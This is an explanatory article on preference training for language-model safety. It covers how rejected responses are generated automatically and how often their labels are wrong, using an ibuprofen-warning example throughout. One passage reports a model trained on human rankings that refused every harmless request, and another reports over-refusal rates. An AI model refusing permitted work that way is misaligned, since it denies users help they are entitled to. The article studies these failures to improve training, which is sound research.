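# Automatically generated hard negatives in safety preference training, and the label errors they bring

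## What is a preference pair, and what makes a rejected response a hard negative?

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, the model receives two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and an optimiser adjusts the model to favour that response. Developers use this method to make chatbots more helpful and safer, for instance so that they warn users about dangerous drug combinations.

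A *preference pair* is a training example made up of a prompt, a *chosen* response (labeled "better") and a *rejected* response. In the classic procedure, people read both responses and pick one. A cheaper procedure starts with a good response, has a program or another language model damage it (a *corruption*), and labels the damaged version as rejected without requiring anyone to read it. The label then records the *corruption intent*, the flaw the generator was instructed to introduce, and is correct only if the damaged response actually contains that flaw.

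Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chosen response reads: "Ibuprofen works for headaches, and it is best to take it with food. It can also cause stomach bleeding, and a blood thinner makes that more likely. Ask your doctor or pharmacist before you take any." A rejected response might keep the first sentence and leave out the rest. The US FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* supports the omitted advice. It lists blood thinners among the things that raise the chance of stomach bleeding, and it tells people who take them to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. The European Society of Cardiology also reported a Danish study of 51,794 people on blood thinners, in which the risk of internal bleeding was 1.79 times higher with ibuprofen.

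### From a comparison to a gradient

A *reward model* turns comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and its training pushes preferred responses towards higher numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. Under it, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

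$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

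In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty holds it close to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training, because the scores are reliable only for text of the kind that the reward model has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible model under this penalised objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

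$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{with the ratio } \rho(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same text, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

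$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(x,y_w) - \log \rho(x,y_l)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and $m$ is the *margin*. In DPO the margin measures how much more strongly the model favours the chosen response than the reference model did. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, set $\beta$ to 0.1. At that value a margin of 3 means that the difference in the bracket has reached 30, which sounds enormous but comes to a tenth of a unit per token (a word or piece of a word) over a response of 300 tokens.

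Differentiating the loss shows how much each pair contributes to an update. For a single pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sigma(-m)\;\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ marks the gradient, the direction in which a quantity grows fastest as the parameters change. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight:

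| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | State of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0.05 | the model clearly agrees with the label |
| 0 | 0.5 | no preference beyond the reference model's |
| −3 | about 0.95 | the model clearly contradicts the label |

Rafailov's group found that a naive version of the loss without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however easy or difficult it is. The weights spread out only as training goes on, falling for pairs the model fits quickly and staying high for those it keeps getting "wrong".

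The same is true of a reward model, with the gap between its two scores replacing $m$. *APLOT* (2025) analyzes a variant in which the gap has to exceed a set minimum. The gradient is strong for a pair whose gap is far below the minimum and vanishes for one whose gap is far above it.

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ does not depend on whether the label is correct. A pair with a margin of −3 gets a weight of 0.95 whether the model is mistaken and has a lot to learn or the model is right and the label is wrong. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, shows that swapping the two responses in a pair multiplies its gradient by $-e^{m}$, which is about −20 at a margin of 3. If a reward model has correctly learned to prefer the ibuprofen answer with the warning by that margin, it would take about twenty correctly labelled copies of the pair to offset one swapped copy.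 *FocalPO* (2025), a variant of DPO, lowers the weight of pairs that strongly contradict the model, but it therefore also neglects the model's real mistakes.

The bracket also affects the update, and its size depends on how the two responses differ. A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over tokens, so if two responses open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. In a pair that differs by one deleted sentence, all of the contrast comes from the point of the deletion onwards.

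### Hard and easy negatives

The idea of a hard negative comes from metric and contrastive learning, which train a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) write that a useful negative example should truly belong to a different class from the item it is compared with, but that the model should currently represent the two as similar. They also point out that the candidates most similar to an item are the most likely to belong to its class.

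Applied to preference pairs, the term *hard negative* means a rejected response that closely resembles a good one but contains a flaw, so telling them apart requires noticing the flaw. A near-copy without a flaw is not a hard negative, because it is also a good response.

Researchers measure resemblance in several ways. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, count a dispreferred response as hard when its reward score is close to that of the preferred one. For mathematics, *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) requires a solution that the model is confident in, that is close to a good one (for example, right except for one or two crucial steps), and that an automatic verifier finds clearly wrong. In *MARD* (2026), which trains a model to predict drug interactions, hard negatives repeat the chosen reasoning byte for byte and differ only in the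 final answer. Kumar's team instead scores difficulty relative to a particular model. They have the model answer the prompt before any safety training, compare that answer with the safe and unsafe responses using embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and treat the pair as harder the closer the model's answer is to the unsafe response.

These measures can disagree. Deleting a one-sentence drug warning from a long answer about ibuprofen hardly changes the text, but a reward model that already responds to such warnings may score the two versions very differently. A small gap in ratings is also ambiguous, because it could indicate either a hard negative or a tie. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that in two preference datasets, of about 61,000 and 7,000 pairs, language models had rated the two responses less than one point apart in roughly half the pairs.

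Hard negatives are useful because an easy rejected response can differ from the chosen one in ways unrelated to safety. Suppose the rejected reply to the ibuprofen question were "yeah take some lol". It lacks the warning, but it is also short, slangy and unpunctuated, and training can widen the margin through any of these differences. Once the margin is wide, the pair's weight is close to zero, so the model may never learn from the missing warning.

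*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in safety training. The experiments used DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the rejected ones from the model being trained, the loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, but the trained models remained easy to jailbreak (manipulate into giving harmful answers). When both came from the model being trained, with a reward model picking the best and worst responses, the loss fell more slowly and attacks succeeded least often. A simple linear classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's responses from the others, which supports the paper's explanation that the models had learned style instead of safety. However, the comparison also changed who wrote the chosen responses, so easy separation is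 not the only possible cause of the difference in results. The rejected responses were also obviously different from GPT-4o's without necessarily being obviously bad.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case more cleanly in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, using programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same prompts and chosen programs, varying only the rejected responses. When the rejected responses were gibberish of the same length, the three larger models did about as well as with more training on the chosen programs alone, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained somewhat more. Real faulty programs worked better than gibberish at every model size, even when paired with the wrong prompts.

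The same experiments suggest that harder negatives are not always better. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the team took several faulty programs per prompt from one small generator and selected either those to which the reference model gave low probability or those to which it gave high probability. Training with the low-probability programs led to 63.14% success on held-out problems, compared with 61.88% for the high-probability ones. The team proposes that near misses share so much with the correct program that they leave DPO little to contrast, which fits the cancellation described above. Wrong labels cannot explain the difference, because unit tests had confirmed that every rejected program was faulty. However, the difference is small, and whether it carries over from code to safety data is an open question. The argument for hard negatives is that they reduce irrelevant differences between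 the two responses, which does not imply that the best negative is the one closest to the original.

### Four results of one corruption

Safety data rarely comes with unit tests. Suppose a generator is instructed to make the earlier ibuprofen answer less safe by removing safety information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, use this type of corruption, which they call "Crucial Omission". It deletes a detail that the response needs in order to be correct, safe or functional, and edits the surrounding text to hide the gap. In their example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses that condition and deletes every account.

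The label should mark as preferred the safer response, meaning the one that leaves the user less likely to come to harm. The same instruction to the generator can lead to different labels, depending on what the original answer contained and how the generator changed it.

| Original (chosen) answer | What the corruption did | Rejected answer, judged on safety | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the warning once | Deleted the warning | Worse | Correct |
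| Gives the warning at the start and again at the end | Deleted the second warning | Equal | False contrast |
| Gives the warning, then adds "You can take up to twelve 200 mg tablets a day" | Deleted the sentence about the dose | Better | Flip |
| Gives the warning once | Garbled the grammar and kept the content | Equal | False contrast on safety, correct on overall quality |

Deleting the only warning yields a true negative, because the remaining text reads as permission to take the tablets. It is a hard negative because that text is still fluent, polite and accurate in what it does say. The other three edits are *failed corruptions*, meaning that the corrupted response is no worse than the original on the intended criterion.

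Because the warning is repeated, the user learns of the danger from either version. A *false contrast* is a label error of this kind, in which two equally good (or equally bad) responses are labeled "better" and "worse". The target margin for such a pair should be zero. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for this by adding pairs with no relevant difference, labeled as ties, to pairs in which a language model has degraded one attribute of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. From the ties, the reward model learns to assign a probability of about one half to either response being better.

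In the dose example, the generator followed its instruction by deleting the tablet limit, which is safety information. But the limit was too high. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* gives a maximum of six in 24 hours for most 200 mg tablets, so the deletion made the answer safer. This is a *flip*, a label error in which the response marked as rejected is the better one. Training on the pair makes the model more likely to give the overdose advice.

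The garbled answer is worse writing but contains the same warning, so whether its label is wrong depends on what the label is meant to measure. The label is correct in a dataset about general quality, but in a safety dataset the pair is a false contrast, and the model learns grammar from an example meant to teach safety. If the garbling made the warning unintelligible to the user, the pair would be a true negative again. A *verified label* therefore needs a stated criterion and someone, usually a human, who has compared the finished responses. A *noise rate*, the share of pairs with a wrong label, also needs a stated type of error, because a dataset with 10% flips has a different problem from one with 10% false contrasts.

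Confusion about the criterion also affects data that has not been automatically corrupted. Kumar's team had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, classify the responses in two widely used preference datasets as safe or unsafe. It judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF safe. The paper calls the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted", which is too strong, because "chosen" there means the safer of two responses, and that ranking can be right even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, according to the paper, rejection reflects lower helpfulness. On safety, the 87.2% therefore covers both false contrasts, where the chosen response is also safe, and flips, where the chosen response is unsafe.

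## How are rejected responses generated automatically?

Deleting sentences on instruction is one way to get a rejected response without paying anyone to read it. Developers also prompt a model to misbehave, request a response of a specified quality, use the output of a model they expect to do worse, or sample several responses and have another model choose which one to reject. Each method relies on a different reason to believe the rejected response is worse, and label errors occur when that reason doesn't hold.

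### Opposed prompts

The simplest method uses two versions of one prompt. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) took a language model that had only been pretrained and had it write the assistant's next reply in a conversation. Just before the reply, they inserted a short description, such as "harmless response" in one version and "harmful response" in the other. The positive version's output became the chosen response, and the negative version's output became the rejected one. No person or model scored the outputs afterwards, so the prompt alone determined the label.

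The team worded the two versions as similarly as possible so that the outputs would differ mainly in the intended quality. For harmlessness, they prepared 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one at random for each of roughly 40,000 conversations. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies, which sharpened the contrast. For example, when a conversation ended with a request for a harmless reply, they marked the previous replies as harmful.

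Some of these descriptions mix criteria. One pair contrasts a "harmless, helpful response" with a "harmful, unhelpful response", and a model can follow the second description by writing a response that is unhelpful but harmless. The label is then right that this response is worse overall, but wrong to mark it as less safe.

The negative description can also have no effect. For example, a model asked who invented the telephone may give the same plain answer under either description. The two outputs are then draws from the same distribution. They may be equally good, which makes the pair a false contrast, or one may be better by chance, in which case the label is wrong half the time. If the description has no effect on 20% of prompts, as many as 10% of all pairs could have flipped labels.

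Yang and colleagues tested the labels indirectly, by training a preference model on them and comparing its choices with human choices on 2,000 existing comparisons. On harmlessness, where chance would give 50%, its choices matched the human ones 52.4% of the time when LLaMA-7B (a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023) had written the training pairs, and 55.9% when the larger LLaMA-30B had. On helpfulness, they matched 64.4% and 66.7% of the time. The harmlessness results give little support to the idea that those labels were accurate. However, they don't directly measure the share of wrong labels, because a model trained on perfect labels can still lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses, and the human labels may contain errors too.

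The model writes the two responses separately, so they usually share little text. The team deliberately gave up examples "closer to the classification boundary" to get "more accurate labels", so most of their rejected responses are easy negatives.

### Completions written to a rank

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a more controlled procedure. It broke a safety policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules then ranked responses by which propositions were true of them. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief apology and refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a response containing the forbidden material ranks last.

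The team then generated responses to fit the ranks, aiming for four completions for each of about 6,700 prompts. A prompt that called for refusal got one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one completion with disallowed content. The model generating them had to be capable of every listed behaviour, so the team used a "helpful-only" model, trained for helpfulness on data without unsafe requests. An LLM judge, a moderation model and other filters then checked that each draft had the intended traits. If it didn't, the pipeline sampled another.

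The label here still comes from the intended rank, but a judge model checks the completion before it enters the dataset. The reliability of that check depends on the judge. On 518 completions that the researchers had labelled by hand, their largest judge assessed 93.6% of propositions correctly, a medium-sized one 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers had tuned the judge's instructions against the same 518 completions, so even the best figure may be somewhat too high. A rank also depends on several propositions. If errors were independent, a judge with 93.6% accuracy would get five propositions all right only 72% of the time.

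The ranking can also be wrong in a way that no check on the completions would catch, because it depends on an automatic system's decision about whether the prompt calls for refusal or help. Mu and colleagues compared this system's decisions with human ones. People agreed with the system on 90% of the prompts it had marked for firm refusal and 85% of those it had marked for a full answer. In the remaining cases, the ranking may be reversed. When the system marks a request for refusal but people think the model should answer it, a perfect refusal ranks highest, and every completion passes its check because each one matches its instructions. If the people are right, the pair of refusal and helpful answer has a flipped label.

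Such errors could do limited damage in this system because the team used the generated comparisons only to fit around twenty weights in a linear formula. They added the formula's result to the score of an ordinary reward model. A formula that small cannot memorise individual mislabelled pairs, but it can learn an error that is consistent across the data. About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit it well.

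Being able to specify which negatives to generate mattered. For comparison, the team also had trained annotators rank completions, and the first model trained on their rankings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-ranked completions, so the reward model had seen many more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one imperfect completion for each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In the final human evaluation, the model trained with the rules avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and over-refusal in 97.0%, compared with 100% and 84.7% for the model trained on the repaired human data. The generated comparisons were only one factor in the rule-trained model's result, because the judge also scored its responses throughout reinforcement learning.

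OpenAI changed the target in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method used for GPT-5, which rates what the model wrote instead of whether it correctly refused. In a supervised stage the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response that the model samples gets the reward

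$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

In this stage, the model generates the bad responses itself, so nobody has to write them in advance. The labels don't depend on whether a deliberate attempt to corrupt a response worked, but either score can still be wrong.

The new reward also changes which of two responses counts as worse. OpenAI's earlier policy called for outright refusal when a request looked too much like one for help with wrongdoing. The 2025 policy allows a broad overview of, for example, well-known tactics used by car thieves. An old pair that prefers a bare refusal to such an overview would be a flip under the new reward. On safety alone, it would be a false contrast, because both responses are acceptable. The new reward can't serve as a safety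 label either, because it can rank a borderline violation above a completely safe but unhelpful response. The violation, with $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$, scores 0.45, while the safe response, with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.3$, scores 0.3.

In a comparison that varied only the safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and refusal training's in 30%. The comparison tested the whole training method, so it can't show whether ordered or sampled negatives are better.

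### Lowering one attribute of a good answer

Unlike OpenAI's two methods, Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, tries to keep a bad response close to a good one by degrading one attribute at a time. It starts with UltraFeedback, a general dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, names five attributes that matter for a good answer, then rewrites the chosen answer, lowering one attribute per rewrite and changing as little else as possible. It also rewrites rejected answers to improve one attribute at a time. The direction of the edit determines the label, so a degraded rewrite is labelled worse than its original and an improved rewrite is labelled better.

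In one example from the paper, the original answer lists two causes of global warming in a table and explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The version with lowered accuracy keeps the table and most of the wording but replaces that explanation with the false claim that the gases make the sky brighter, so it is a hard negative with a correct label.

Other attributes are less dependable. For the same question, Gemini listed the features that raise or lower each attribute, and it included "omission of essential details or context" among those that increase conciseness. An edit based on this entry would make the answer shorter and worse, but it would be labeled an improvement. In safety data, the opposite edit can also produce a wrong label. A model told to make the ibuprofen answer less concise could add a second sentence about bleeding, or add the missing maximum dose, and the safer answer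 would be labeled as rejected.

Edits also change other features. A more complete answer, for example, is usually longer. To stop the reward model from learning to prefer length, the team takes pairs from the original and the edited data, places them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the tie label is correct for relevance. It is less reliable for safety, because an answer that advises taking twelve ibuprofen tablets a day is more dangerous than the same answer without that advice, even under a question about gardening.

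The researchers also tried to make ties by having the model raise a worse answer's content to the level of a better one while keeping the worse answer's style. They found that the content did not match perfectly. The degraded answers depend on the same sort of instruction, so there is little reason to expect those edits to be exact either. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect edits can introduce noise.

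#### What Crome checks

The appendices describe some verification, but little of it checks the label. One step reviews the list of attributes for coherence before the model edits any answers. Another runs automated checks on the finished pairs, and the only example given is fluency scoring. Fluency scoring can't show whether the intended flaw is present, because a successful hard negative is fluent and so is an answer that lost nothing important in the edit.

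Then there is a filter based on a baseline reward model, which the team trained on the original pairs only. Let $p$ be the probability that the baseline gives to the response labelled as better. The filter keeps a preference pair only if

$$|p - 1| > 0.2,$$

which means that it discards pairs whose label the baseline already supports with more than 80% confidence. For ties it uses 0.5 in place of 1. The purpose is to spend training on informative examples, and as a way of finding those it is sensible. As a check on labels it works backwards. If an edit has accidentally improved an answer, a competent baseline will prefer the edited version, contradict the label and cause the filter to keep the pair.

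To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 edited pairs are flips, and the baseline is more than 80% confident in the truly better answer for 60% of pairs and in the truly worse answer for 5%. The filter then keeps 360 of the 900 correct pairs and 95 of the 100 flips, so the share of flips rises from 10% to 21%. Crome's actual pipeline generates about eleven new pairs for every original one, and the final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so fewer than a quarter of the generated pairs pass the checks and the filter.

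Despite this, the method improved the reward models. On the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks a better response above a worse one, a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 87.14% with the extra data and 77.48% without it. RRM, an earlier method that contrasts an answer to the question with answers to other questions, scored 74.70%, which is 12.44 percentage points below the new method. The new method scored 83.51% when a weaker, openly available model did the editing. Srivastava and colleagues also cite a safety gain of up to 13.18%, which doesn't match any difference in their main results table.

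The advantage was smaller when the reward model was used to pick the best of 32 responses to each prompt. Attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time, against 42.1% with the model trained only on the original data. Refusals of harmless prompts were almost unchanged, at 6.0% and 5.8%. These results suggest that the generated pairs do more good than harm. They don't measure how many of the labels are wrong, since this kind of improvement is possible even with some wrong labels.

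### Perturbation by error type

Some developers corrupt both the answer and the reasoning that leads to it. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models that take both images and text. Before replying, the model writes a trace of calls to "virtual tools", which are reasoning steps defined in text. The tools fall into stages for perceiving the image, reasoning about intent and risk, and deciding what to do. For each input, a planner selects the tools and the order in which the model may use them.

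For DPO the team built 18,654 pairs. The chosen side is a trace and final answer from the normal pipeline. For the rejected side, a model perturbs the trace and answer for the same input so that they contain a particular kind of error:

- the trace leaves out a tool that the input requires
- it uses an unsuitable tool
- the steps do not follow logically from one another
- the content is semantically inconsistent
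- the trace leads to an unsafe or low-quality answer.

A trace is labeled as rejected because an error was requested in it. The method section doesn't describe any step in which a person or a judge compares the finished traces to confirm that the rejected one is worse.

Some of these errors would be easy to check, because the trace records the name and stage of every tool. A short program could detect a missing tool or a forbidden order, but not whether the missing tool mattered. Suppose a user sends a photograph of two medicine packets and asks whether the medicines are safe to take together. The perturbed trace skips the step that analyses the user's intent, but the final answer still warns about bleeding. Rejecting this response is correct if the label measures whether the procedure was followed, but if it measures the safety of what the user reads, the pair is a false contrast. DPO cannot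 separate the skipped step from the safe answer, because it treats the trace and the answer as one text and lowers the probability of both.

The researchers had a suitable judge in Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available vision-language model. They use it in a later reinforcement learning stage to score each response for task success, safety, helpfulness and quality of tool use. They could have scored both responses in each DPO pair the same way with little extra work, though this would have added the judge's own errors.

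Over the whole training process, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model improved its safety score from 53.21 to 86.34, and a 3-billion-parameter version improved from 29.39 to 84.40. The process also included supervised training on 6,000 examples and reinforcement learning on another 6,000, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrupted traces.

### A weaker or less safe model

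Developers can take the rejected response from a weaker model instead of asking a capable model to answer badly. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, marked as chosen, with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, marked as rejected. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model built on the same base with help from much stronger models such as GPT-4o. They argue that this worked because preference training can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is impressive.

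This method labels the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. It assumes that the larger model writes better responses, which can be true on average but false for a particular pair. If the larger model writes the better response to 70% of prompts, the other 30% of pairs are flips or false contrasts. Training can still succeed, because the correct pairs outnumber the rest and together push the model in the right direction. That is less reassuring for safety, where the larger model may do worse on a rare but dangerous type of prompt if, for instance, it knows enough to give detailed harmful instructions.

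Cai's team avoided this problem in their programming experiments, where small models supplied the faulty programs, because unit tests had confirmed every fault. In safety training, the usual substitute for such tests is to generate responses with a model that lacks safety training and assume they will be unsafe.

Evaluation results from Mu and colleagues at OpenAI suggest caution about trusting a less safe model to produce unsafe responses. They gave their helpful-only model 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their own judge classified 69.3% of the completions as free of disallowed content, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 85.7% that way. They used these completions as a baseline, not as negatives. A developer who used them as negatives and assumed that each contained the harmful material requested would have been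 wrong about most of them. The order of the pair could still be right, because a rambling or evasive reply can be worse than a good refusal without being unsafe. Careful developers therefore prompt the less safe model for the specific violation and then check that the response contains it, as Mu and colleagues did when generating their ranked completions.

This method also makes it hard to control how much the responses differ, because two models usually vary in style as well as in safety.

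### Sampling and scoring

The remaining common method compares responses without corrupting any of them. Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt from one model, then use an LLM judge or a reward model to pick the better one. When the scores come from a language model and are used for reinforcement learning, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge's preference becomes the label, so there is no separate check on whether the label is correct.

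Yang and colleagues mainly compared opposed prompts with this method. They showed the judge both responses as options A and B, and turned the probabilities it assigned to the two letters into a label. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both responses help, and the judge assigned them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. Most pairs in the dataset had labels even closer to a tie.

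A label of 0.58 for two equally bad responses is at least a mild error, since the correct label is 0.5. Many pipelines round it up to a firm preference, which trains the model as if one response were clearly better. When the researchers tried rounding with the 7-billion-parameter judge, GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with opposed prompts on 85.3% of harmlessness comparisons.

Small judges could also produce preference models that performed below chance. Models trained on pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people about harmlessness only 35.6% of the time, and those trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge agreed 45.7% of the time. The team suggests that a small judge asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and select the worse one. In several cases the judge's instructions also called for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.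 Adding worked examples to the instructions raised agreement to 57.0% with the larger judge but only to 40.6% with the smaller one.

To test the effect of the labels separately from the way the responses were written, the researchers kept the responses from the opposed prompts but replaced the prompt-based labels with a judge's scores. This made the result much worse with the 7-billion-parameter model, where GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model, that share fell to 54.6%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the rescored labels in 63.6% of comparisons. The smaller model was more reliable at producing a contrast between responses than at recognising one, but this advantage largely disappeared at the larger size.

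Those judges date from 2023, and far better ones are available now, so developers have less reason to trust an instruction over a comparison of the finished texts. But a better judge doesn't change which pairs are available. Two samples from one model under one prompt are often about equally safe, and a judge forced to choose will still pick a winner. *More is Less* takes the best and worst of many samples, which makes a real difference in safety more likely but also makes the two responses easier to tell apart.

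### Improving the worse answer instead

CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) creates a better response instead of a worse one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo make small revisions to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the weaker model they wanted to train. The revision became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Training on 32,000 such pairs, with a variant of DPO suited to them, closed 45% of the gap between the two models on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult general questions. The revised pairs gave better results than the other datasets they compared.

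In the ibuprofen example, CLAIR would start from a model's answer that lacks the warning about blood thinners and add the warning. The two texts would be as similar as if a generator had deleted the warning from a complete answer, but the model really made this mistake, whereas a corrupted answer may contain one that the model would never make. The chosen response can also be better than anything the model could have written, which isn't possible with a method that only damages existing answers.

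Improving an answer is also a more natural task for the generator than writing a subtly dangerous one, because developers train models to write correct and safe text. A safety-trained generator may refuse to write the dangerous answer, or may write one that is in fact harmless. Improvement therefore probably fails less often, but the benchmark results cannot confirm this because they measure the trained model, not the labels.

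Revising an answer to improve it can also produce bad pairs. If the original answer already contains the warning, the reviser may only polish the wording, which makes the pair a false contrast on safety. If the reviser adds a wrong dose, the pair is a flip. If it replaces a sound answer with advice to ask a doctor about everything, the trained model learns to over-refuse. Crome's upward edits, which raise one attribute of a rejected answer, carry the same risks.

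| Method | Source of the label | Closeness of the pair | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts | The instruction in each prompt, with no later check | Usually distant, since the model writes each response separately | False contrast where the instruction has no effect, with some flips by chance |
| Completions written to a rank | The intended rank, after a judge confirms the traits | Moderate between good and flawed refusals, distant for disallowed content | Flip where the system misjudges whether the prompt calls for refusal |
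| Lowering one attribute | The direction of the edit, with checks that do not test the label | Very close | False contrast where the edit removes nothing important, flip where it removes something harmful |
| Perturbation by error type | The error requested from the generator | Close, with the same input and trace format | False contrast on safety where only the trace is worse |
| Weaker or less safe model | The identity of the model | Usually distant in style | Flip or false contrast on prompts where the weaker model does well |
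| Sampling and scoring | The score from a judge or reward model | Variable, and often close | False contrast between near-equals, flip where the judge is biased |
| Improving the worse answer | The direction of the revision | Close | False contrast where the revision is cosmetic, flip where it adds an error |

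## How often is the rejected response really worse?

Knowing how a method can fail doesn't tell a developer how often it does. Someone has to examine the finished pairs, and the answer depends on which of these claims they check:

- *Requested*: a developer told a generator to introduce a flaw.
- *Changed*: the new text differs from the original.
- *Worse*: the new text is worse than the original on the intended criterion.

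A pipeline usually records that it requested a worse answer, but the "rejected" label is correct only if the answer actually became worse. The label is therefore wrong when the answer comes back unchanged. It is also wrong for the ibuprofen answer, which lost one of its two warnings but did not become worse as a result.

### Requests that change nothing

Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) is from outside preference training, but it shows how far the changes made to a text can differ from the changes requested, because it logged every edit. The study tested how easily false passages mislead a retrieval-augmented system, in which a program looks up passages related to a question and a language model answers from them. It corrupted the passages using three fixed rules, which replaced a named person or place with another, altered a number, or inserted a negation (Barack Obama "was never" the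 44th president).

The program retrieved three passages for each of 49 questions, some of them repeats. It then tried to corrupt one, two or three of the passages with each rule, using three random draws per combination, for a total of 1,323 cases. In 418 of them (32%), the rule changed nothing. Many of the passages contained no number, or no name that was in the substitution table, so the corresponding rule had nothing to edit. When the program tried to alter all three passages, the number rule succeeded in 6% of cases, the name rule in 29% and the negation rule in 37%.

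With the log, the results could be sorted by how many passages the rule had actually changed. Among questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages, 0.4% of answers became wrong when the rule changed nothing, 35.7% when it changed one passage, 54.0% when it changed two and 72.0% when it changed three. Sorting by the number of changes requested would have mixed unchanged cases with corrupted ones and made the effect of corruption look weaker than it was. The rates come from one small model and 37 distinct questions, so they are weak evidence about other systems.

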